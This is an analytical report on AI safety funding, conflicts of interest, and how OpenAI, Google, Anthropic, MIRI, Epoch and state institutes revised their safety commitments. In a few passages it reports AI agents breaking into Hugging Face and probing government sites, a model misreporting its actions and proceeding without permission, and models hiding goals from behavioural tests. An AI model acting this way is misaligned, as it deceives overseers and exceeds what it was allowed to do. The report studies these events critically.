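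The largest funder is still Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), it granted roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* puts the total for six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion that year. If Coefficient is one of the six, it supplied about two-thirds of their money across all causes. Its share of AI safety funding is harder to estimate because there is no complete total for the field.

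Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could lead to donations much larger than those sums. Pollard reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and that its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. Many of its 5,300 employees also hold shares, but cannot sell or donate most of them until spring 2027.

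| Source | Amount | Share for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grants for long-term risks, 2025 | Nearly $490 million | Most of it |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion pledged, at the listing price | The founders will decide |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares, or about $75 billion at the listing valuation | Unclear |
| Anthropic's staff | Unknown, but the company matches their gifts of shares | Each donor will decide |
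| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Nearly all of it |

The amounts are not comparable because Coefficient has already awarded its grants, while the value of the founders' pledge will depend on the share price, and most of it may go to other causes. Other governments also fund AI safety work, and frontier AI companies pay their own safety researchers, but neither group publishes the figures needed for a reliable total.

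Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Stan worries most that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how much those companies are worth. Redwood Research, for example, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. It was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

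When grants depend on share prices, a market crash can narrow what a movement pursues. The Garland Fund planned to pay for four kinds of lawsuit, but its losses in the crash cut the plan to one kind, although nobody had decided that the other three mattered less. If Anthropic's share price fell by a tenth, the founders' pledge would be worth about $11 billion less, a loss more than twenty times what Coefficient gave for long-term risks in 2025.

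### The charge that effective altruists are too close to the industry

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. He wants humanists to lead the opposition to these companies instead. AI Frontiers published the essay on 19 November 2026, as Anthropic was going public.

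Only the first of these charges is about money. Someone can think it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity without owning any shares. Williams could therefore be right about what some effective altruists believe and wrong about how their investments have affected them, or the reverse.

Funders' financial interest in AI is well documented. Coefficient's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, made their money from Facebook, but Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Many of the next large donors will have grown rich by building Anthropic's models, and some of their money may go to organisations that test those models or campaign for limits on them.

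None of this shows that anyone has changed a decision. Many effective altruists went to work at Anthropic, or invested in it, because they already thought a safety-minded company should be at the frontier. The money could still make that belief harder to give up, since a donor who came to think Anthropic should stop would be arguing for something that could reduce the value of their planned gifts. To show this effect, a critic would need evidence like the letters between Ernst and White, or a pattern of funders turning down groups that oppose the companies.

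Two events partly answer Williams. A spokesperson said that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit. This removes their private gain, but if the non-profit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away depends on Anthropic's success. Redwood's work on the break-in suggests that Coefficient's grantees can investigate a frontier company. Harsh findings about Anthropic would be a better test, because the company in this case was OpenAI, and a donor with a stake in Anthropic has little reason to protect Anthropic's main rival.

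The Trump administration makes almost the opposite complaint. It attacks effective altruists for spreading fear of AI, as *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes. These attacks suggest that the movement doesn't completely serve the industry's interests. But the two complaints are compatible, because effective altruists could press for strict rules on the whole industry and still be unwilling to say that Anthropic should close.

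Jacobin adds that AI safety no longer meets effective altruism's own tests for a good cause, which favour problems that other donors neglect and that money can help to solve. The article cites Anthropic's valuation as proof that nobody neglects AI, but investors gave Anthropic that money to build and sell models. Far less is available for checking those models independently. The article argues more convincingly that much safety research also makes models more capable. If so, a donor who holds shares in an AI company has a financial reason to prefer that research to a campaign against the company.

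Some of this could be tested by comparing AI safety organisations before and after Anthropic staff can sell their shares. Before spring 2027, a researcher could record which organisations criticise Anthropic by name or support a ban on more powerful systems, then later check whether those that took Anthropic money had changed more than those that did not. The researcher would also need to know which organisations asked for the money and did not get it, because donors may choose groups that were already friendly.

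### What funders can do about their own influence

There is little direct evidence on how well funders' remedies work, but the Garland Fund tried several. Its early rule against controlling grantees resembled today's unrestricted grants, which let the recipient decide how to spend the money. While the rule lasted, the Fund gave money to the NAACP's existing campaign against lynching. After dropping the rule, it gave the NAACP money for a plan that Ernst had helped write. This is only one case, and the Fund was also running out of money when it dropped the rule.

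The Fund had influence even under the early rule. Applicants knew that its directors preferred labour and education, and Du Bois's study of schools received $5,000, more than the two grants against lynching combined. A charity that needs a new grant every year also has reason to keep its donor happy, even if it can spend the current grant freely. An unrestricted grant should therefore protect a charity better if it lasts several years instead of one.

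Having several donors should also help, as resource dependence theory predicts. The NAACP had no other large donor when it negotiated with Ernst, which left White in a weak position. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having several donors helps less if they all hold Anthropic shares, because they would all have less to give if the share price fell, and they may all be reluctant to see the company restrained.

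Donors could reduce that problem by selling their shares before they give, and charities could sell donated shares as soon as they receive them. Selling is especially important for the shares Anthropic gives to match its employees' donations. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*, these shares carry a claim on profits but no general vote. A charity that kept them would gain from Anthropic's growth but have no say in how it grew.

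Rules on conflicts of interest are harder to design in a small field. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers advised the foundation and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. Outsiders could consider these ties when judging the grant, but they could not learn from the disclosure whether the foundation would have made the same grant to strangers.

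Barring people with a conflict of interest can also deprive a board of knowledge. Witt notes that the Garland Fund's directors knew most about the causes in which they were personally involved. Their conflicts were ideological and did not enrich anyone, but more and more of the fund's grants went to projects that insiders had sponsored. Johnson represented the NAACP and sat on the board that was deciding whether to fund it. If he was one of the six directors who voted for the grant, a rule against voting on one's own organisation would have produced a tie. Barring him from the discussion as well would have excluded the director who had argued most clearly for the campaign against lynching. Letting such a director speak but not vote would keep that knowledge available to the board, but it would work only if enough of the other directors had no stake in the result.

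## What the documents of AI companies show

Frontier AI companies are under more financial pressure than any grant-funded charity because they need investors' money to train models and customers' money to repay it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all made written promises about safety, which outsiders can compare with later versions. Outsiders can only identify a broken promise if it was specific, so this comparison tends to make the companies that promised most look worst.

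### OpenAI's promises on openness, profit and safety

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. They said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that it would encourage its researchers to publish. They argued that once human-level AI was within reach, it would be important to have a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

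OpenAI restated its mission in a charter in April 2018 and also describes it in its yearly tax filings. US tax officials can use the wording in those filings to judge whether a non-profit is keeping to its purpose. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compiles that wording for 2016 to 2024.

| Filing for | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To benefit "humanity as a whole", with no need for financial return, and to share its plans openly |
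| 2018 | Drops the promise to share its plans |
| 2021 | Replaces helping the world to build safe AI with building and deploying it itself |
| 2022 | Adds that its AI will "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | Keeps one sentence, which mentions neither safety nor financial return |

There is a good case for dropping the promise of openness, because publishing a recipe for dangerous AI is itself dangerous. OpenAI gave this reason in its 2018 charter, a year before it set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had given a similar reason in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI released eight years later. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Someone who wanted AI to benefit humanity could accept the change, but researchers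 who joined because of the openness may not have known that it was temporary. By March 2023, when OpenAI withheld nearly all the technical details of its model GPT-4, it cited "the competitive landscape" as well as safety.

Most commentary on the filings has been about the word "safely". Fortune (2026) reported that the word had been in every earlier filing, but Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added it only in 2022. The earlier versions did mention safe AI technology. In Claims Journal (2026), Alnoor Ebrahim linked the word's removal to OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profit. However, the sentence that remains is almost identical to the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI wrote that charter while it was still purely a non-profit, and the charter also promised research on long-term safety, so the return to that sentence is weak evidence of drift.

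The deletion of the words about financial return is stronger evidence, because it matched a change in OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI said in 2019 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. A supporter of the founding aim could accept this reason if only a rich laboratory could affect how AI turned out. But the founders had said that not needing to make a financial return would let them concentrate on doing good, and a need for billions does not replace that safeguard. Whether anything else replaced it depends on the legal limits that OpenAI and its investors accepted.

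The charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Few companies would make this promise. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. An obvious candidate is a company founded by former OpenAI employees. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, so it can keep competing without ever clearly breaking the promise.

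### Two breaks at OpenAI

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving to start a new project with a handful of colleagues. They had told OpenAI that the project, which became Anthropic, would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei has since denied that he left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and has said he wanted to pursue his own vision with people he trusted instead of arguing with someone else's vision.

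The two companies' early records suggest that the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic were more cautious than those who stayed. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and kept it for safety research, while OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In March 2023 Anthropic said it did not usually publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress.

That difference has narrowed. Anthropic began selling Claude the same month, and the forecast about products was entirely wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic has reduced the overall risk compared with a world without it. That may be so, but the split also added a strong competitor to the race, and both companies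 later gave that race as a reason for loosening their commitments.

OpenAI's second break was over staff and computing power. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised to give the work, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Former staff told reporters that the team had never received its 20 per cent.

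OpenAI said it was integrating long-term safety research across the company. This could be a justified revision, because researchers who work alongside the people training a model may have more effect on it than a separate team. But a disinterested reader would need evidence that as many people and as much computing power still went to the problem, and OpenAI did not publish those figures. It ended a four-year project after ten months, with the problem still unsolved. This is the clearest case for drift at OpenAI. Leike's testimony needs some discounting because he joined Anthropic within weeks, but his complaint also strained his relations with a company where he had worked for years.

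### Google's pledge on weapons

Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. In June 2018, Google published a set of AI principles after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed four kinds of AI that Google would not build, including weapons and any surveillance technology that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

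On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that "supports national security". The new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law.

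The best argument that the revision was justified comes from Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A complete ban on weapons also rules out systems that shoot down missiles aimed at cities, and someone who had wanted Google's AI to spare people from harm might well have changed their mind about excluding those systems. But the reason Hassabis and Manyika gave supports working with democratic governments, and the old principles already allowed much of that work. It does not explain why Google removed the whole list, including the line on surveillance, when it could have kept a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Hassabis had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

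Google also stood to gain from dropping its rule against weapons. By the end of 2024 both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced partnerships with defence contractors, so keeping the rule would have left that market to Google's rivals. Judging by the reasons Google gave, the change looks more like drift than revision, though deleting the rule does not show that Google has built any weapons.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

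Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied levels of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, interprets this commitment as having implied a pause whenever safeguards fell short.

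| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Widens the exception, and requires tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds thresholds, including one for automating entry-level AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Exempts more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
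| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause, and adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Clarify that Anthropic may still pause, revise thresholds and extend outside review |

The commitment to pause weakened in stages. Under version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. From version 2.0, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the commitment.

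Anthropic made two smaller changes to its rules, one just after it missed a deadline and the other just before it first applied a standard. In the change log on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It then doubled the interval between rounds. Its reason was sensible, since rushing makes tests worse, and it had disclosed the lapse itself. The change of May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic had required its ASL-3 security to stop all but highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, and it now exempted all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model covered by the ASL-3 standard. The narrower standard may have been the only achievable one, but drift would predict this timing.

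Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a pause would not have convinced other companies or governments of the danger. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could put some of the higher safeguards in place. For instance, the RAND think tank had judged that its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible".

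Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved protection against theft by states into the second group. It added a public list of safety goals, called the Roadmap, and promised a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. It also promised outside review of these reports in certain circumstances. From April, a trust that helps govern Anthropic could request a review in other circumstances.

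Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to favour it cautiously. They pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger an expensive safeguard or a pause. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also listed promises Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff or requiring the board's approval before releasing very capable models.

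The case for drift rests mainly on timing. Under version 2.2, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 it judged that its newest model had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. But Anthropic had already begun to publish similar reports without waiting for a model to reach the threshold, and the new Risk Reports cover much of the same material.

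The remaining threshold for AI research is much higher and would be met if AI helped to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-offering document of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what its current models had done. Under the old policy, a model at about this level would probably have needed protection against theft by states, and without that protection Anthropic would have had to pause or openly use its exception. Anthropic dropped the commitment less than nine months before it might have become very expensive to keep. Once the threshold is met, the latest version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires research projects on security, fuller monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development and an outside review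 of its Risk Reports.

Someone who wanted only to prevent a catastrophe could probably accept that no company should promise security that nobody knows how to build, but they would have less reason to accept the removal of the whole commitment. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause and prominently stated what kind of conduct by rivals would release it from that promise. It had also benefited when people read the promise more strictly. Williams and Freund write that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Like OpenAI's openness, the commitment to pause may have attracted people who did not know how easily the company could withdraw it.

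### When "rivals would go ahead anyway" is a good reason

All three companies have cited competition. OpenAI did so in its own safety policy in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument may be correct. It is also what a company would say if competition were wearing away its principles, so an outsider learns very little from hearing it. As a case for staying at the frontier, it depends on three claims:

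1. Rivals will build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.
2. They will do so just as quickly if this company holds back.
3. By staying at the frontier, the company reduces the total risk by more than its own models add.

Anthropic relied on a forecast of what its rivals would do when it dropped its commitment. Its current policy concedes that a situation where one company pauses while others continue "has not yet arisen", but Anthropic thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Preparing early can be wise, since a company that waits for a crisis may have to rewrite its rules in a hurry. But it is easier for a company to let its interests influence a forecast than its account of something that has already happened, and version 2.0 already included an exception that would apply if the situation arose.

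Anthropic's account of its own influence is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals would move just as fast without it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have now done so. If rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards, some might also copy its restraint. They might also copy its retreat, as Williams and Freund fear. Anthropic's best reply is that rivals give up little by adopting a written policy or a filter for dangerous questions, whereas a pause could lose them their position in the market. Rivals that copied those safeguards might still refuse to pause.

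Events in 2026 made the forecast look less certain, though they did not settle the question. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in July after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it moved resources to safety. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later that month OpenAI stopped training again after its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

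OpenAI's pauses show that a leading rival will sometimes stop without a law or an agreement, but OpenAI was reacting to its own accidents and might not have stopped just because Anthropic had. Trump's response supports Anthropic's judgement that the federal government would be slow to impose a limit on everyone.

Even if all three claims are true, they justify keeping up with rivals but not necessarily leading them. We would also expect a company that sincerely believed the argument to promise restraint if its rivals agreed to the same, and to campaign for rules that bound them all. Anthropic has made that promise in an appendix to its policy. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that its campaigning fell short of what its own logic required. By November Amodei was proposing a law with outside testing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself and control over the pace of frontier development.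 Anthropic does worse by this standard on the question of leading. Amodei argues that a company can raise its rivals' standards more effectively by leading, which gives Anthropic a safety reason to do what its shareholders would want anyway.

### Models that companies held back

Competition does not always override safety. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. But in alignment tests it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead.

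This is evidence against simple drift, because OpenAI's own researchers raised the problem and the company gave up a launch over it. The loss was limited, though, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An agent that misreports its work is also a bad product, so customers and the public wanted much the same thing in this case. OpenAI was also under political pressure. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to Siddiqui, OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power, which would have made a slower launch easier to accept.

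Anthropic held back a model two months later. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

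Anthropic still holds models back after dropping its promise to do so, which counts against the view that it rewrote its policy to avoid ever stopping. But it delayed only a release, while the old commitment also covered training. Anthropic also chose how long to delay and can end the delay at any time. The old commitment was meant for cases where Anthropic's leaders would prefer to continue, and a voluntary delay cannot show what they would do then.

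Anthropic's changes also only partly fit the theory of normalised deviance. The company loosened its own limits after several releases without a catastrophe, as the theory predicts, but it did not give that record as the reason.

### Promises and conduct

A company can break a promise that its documents still make. OpenAI's charter still promised research on long-term safety on the day the company dissolved its team for that research. Documents can also change later than the company does. OpenAI was selling access to its models by 2020, but its tax filings did not mention deploying them until the one for 2021. Comparing texts would therefore have missed the first change and dated the second too late.

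Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons show how hard it is to detect such a gap from outside. Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous questions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic had not considered those platforms when it wrote its first Risk Report in February 2026. It disclosed the gap in its August report and changed its estimate of February's risk from "very low" to "low". In a separate lapse on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to one of its most capable models through a route that stayed open for several weeks.

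These disclosures support the claim that the Risk Reports were a real addition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) said he had been wrong to doubt their value, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to reveal. He added that this assumed it was not leaving out the worst. Outsiders could not have found the gap by reading the policy, and learned of it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

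The Roadmap has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months before its target date. Anthropic set this goal itself and judged in its own report whether it had succeeded. Finishing early may mean that the company worked hard or that it chose an easy goal.

Comparing companies by their documents is also unfair to those that promise or disclose more. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with a log of changes, so anyone can list what it has changed. A company that never promised to pause cannot break that promise, and one that edits a web page without notice may escape criticism. If critics count only broken promises, companies will learn to make fewer. It would be fairer to ask every frontier AI company for the same facts about its conduct each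 year, such as the share of its computing power that went to safety research and how many launches it delayed after failed tests.

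## What AI safety charities, state institutes and campaigners have done

Charities, state institutes and campaign groups have no models to sell, so they face little of the pressure that launch dates put on companies. Charities need donors instead, institutes need the support of whichever ministers are in office, and campaign groups need public attention. Few have published limits as detailed as Anthropic's, so broken promises are harder to find. But several have publicly explained why they changed course, and outsiders can compare those explanations with what the organisations did next.

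### MIRI's turn from research to campaigning

MIRI spent most of its first two decades studying how to build an AI smarter than people without causing a disaster, but it now campaigns to stop anyone from building one. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). In December 2020 his colleague Nate Soares had written that MIRI's main research programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. GPT-4 and its predecessor were then more capable than some staff had expected, which suggested that less time was left for research. Officials and the public also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but he knew of no plan with better odds.

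*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI changed its spending to match. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, it budgeted about $3.2 million for outreach in 2026 and $2.3 million for research (MIRI, 2025). Most of that research is now about how governments could enforce a halt, and MIRI supports only a little technical alignment work.

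MIRI's founding aim survived this change, on the broad reading that seemed fairer earlier. MIRI still says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, so it wants a long delay rather than a permanent ban. The change brought MIRI no obvious financial advantage. It warned that past donors might not support campaigning, and its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in 2025, but MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting it than the book earned.

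MIRI may have taken up a new cause to give itself a reason to stay open. In 2021 and 2022 it had money and staff but no plan it believed in, much like the March of Dimes after the polio vaccine. However, two years before it had a replacement, MIRI announced that its main programme had failed, which an organisation concerned mainly with its own survival would be unlikely to do. MIRI's case is evidence against the prediction that leaders with a stake in an organisation won't end a main programme they judge useless, but it is weak evidence, because MIRI is small and was never close to shutting down.

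One of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research that regulators could use, and that persuading decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than legislation in the next one to three years. Almost three years later, the United States still has no federal limit on frontier development, which supports the colleague's forecast. But MIRI's pessimism about research has held up too. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which gives him a strong reason to sound optimistic, but Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one.

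The change was probably a justified revision, but campaigning brings a temptation to pursue media coverage because it is much easier to count than government action. MIRI reports that interviews with the book's authors have reached millions of people, though it says its goal is not media coverage but an adequate response from governments.

### Epoch AI and the founders of Mechanize

Epoch AI has changed its aim much less than MIRI has changed its methods. Its founders wrote in *Announcing Epoch* (2022) that they would clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with as large an effect on society as the industrial revolution, to inform funders, officials and researchers. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, described the mission in *What is Epoch?* (2025) as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading. Over those three years Epoch built up public data on models,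 chips and computing power, as it had said it would.

In April 2025 one of its co-founders, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces and training data that AI can use to learn people's jobs, and it hopes eventually to automate the whole economy. Dyos (2025) reported the hostile reaction in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Many people in AI safety felt that donations meant to reduce the risks of AI had instead paid to train a team that would speed up AI development.

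That complaint rests on an aim that Epoch had never stated. Sevilla wrote that its staff disagreed about whether faster AI progress would be good for society, and that Epoch was neutral. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had already left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their users. People who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to make it safer both had to leave Epoch to do so, as one would expect if Epoch was keeping to its own purpose.

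Donors still had some reason to feel misled. Epoch began with an adviser from Open Philanthropy. In a discussion below the 2022 announcement, one of its staff recalled at least three times when Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic. By 2025 it was willing to do work that advanced AI if the main purpose was public understanding. Its aim had stayed the same, but it seemed less worried about side effects. A donor who cared mainly about preventing harm could reasonably object, particularly after Sevilla said he had grown more sceptical of AI risk.

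OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models, from Epoch and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's role only if they asked. Sevilla called this a mistake and promised to tell all contributors in future and to keep ownership of new tests. He was hesitant about testing unreleased models for AI companies, because confidentiality agreements might prevent Epoch from publishing what it learned. That is a good reason for an organisation with Epoch's mission to turn down paid work, and whether it continues to do so will be better evidence of its commitment to that mission than its mission statement.

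### The renamed state institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. That June the US Commerce Department replaced its own with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, see both changes as part of a retreat from checking for catastrophic risks. They note that the international AI summits also changed theme, from "Safety" at Bletchley in 2023 to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. They acknowledge that each change had its own cause, and report that outside evaluators, including the British institute, gained more access to unreleased models over the same period.

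The British institute's name changed more than its work. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a much greater loss to people who wanted it to examine discrimination than to those who wanted it to prevent severe harm. The institute also kept working on risks that few people would associate with the word "security". In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

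The American change was more fundamental. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI still tests models for dangers such as help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as CAISI's head of safety. But the Commerce Department also told CAISI to resist foreign regulation of American technology and to assess rival countries' models. An institute that is supposed to help American companies compete has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, even if its testers are as capable as before.

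The Commerce Department cited no evidence that the dangers had shrunk, so the purposes it added look more like drift than revision. An elected government is entitled to give a state institute new priorities, but that right does not make the new priorities better at preventing harm. Congress had not fixed the old institute's purpose in law, so the department could change it with an announcement.

Seth and Sankarapu add that more testing may not bring much more assurance. A model that hides a dangerous goal during a test gives the same answers as one without such a goal, so evaluators would need to examine what happens inside the model. The extra access has mostly let them observe behaviour, which helps them find out what a model can do but cannot show that it has no hidden goal.

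### The factions in autumn 2026

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes the argument over AI as having many sides rather than two. Four factions want companies to be more careful, though for different reasons.

| Faction | Examples | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Safer models, and increasingly rules for the whole industry |
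| Policy groups | Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | Laws on testing, transparency and specific harms |
| Campaigners for a pause or ban | PauseAI, Stop AI, ControlAI, MIRI | A halt to the development of more powerful AI |
| Critics of present harms | Timnit Gebru, AI Now Institute | Fairness, accountability and less corporate power |

The insiders and the campaigners have moved closer on policy. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body to test models before release, and Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. MIRI reports that AI company heads and more than a thousand employees have since called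 for a possible slowdown.

They still disagree about whether a worried researcher should work at a frontier AI company in the meantime. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left, although they seem to hold much the same view of the danger. Justen writes that people close to Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as hypocritical, while people close to Open Philanthropy tend to see it as the cautious company that might prevent a disaster. The second group has had close ties to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, and Holden Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Justen discloses that Open Philanthropy funds his employer.

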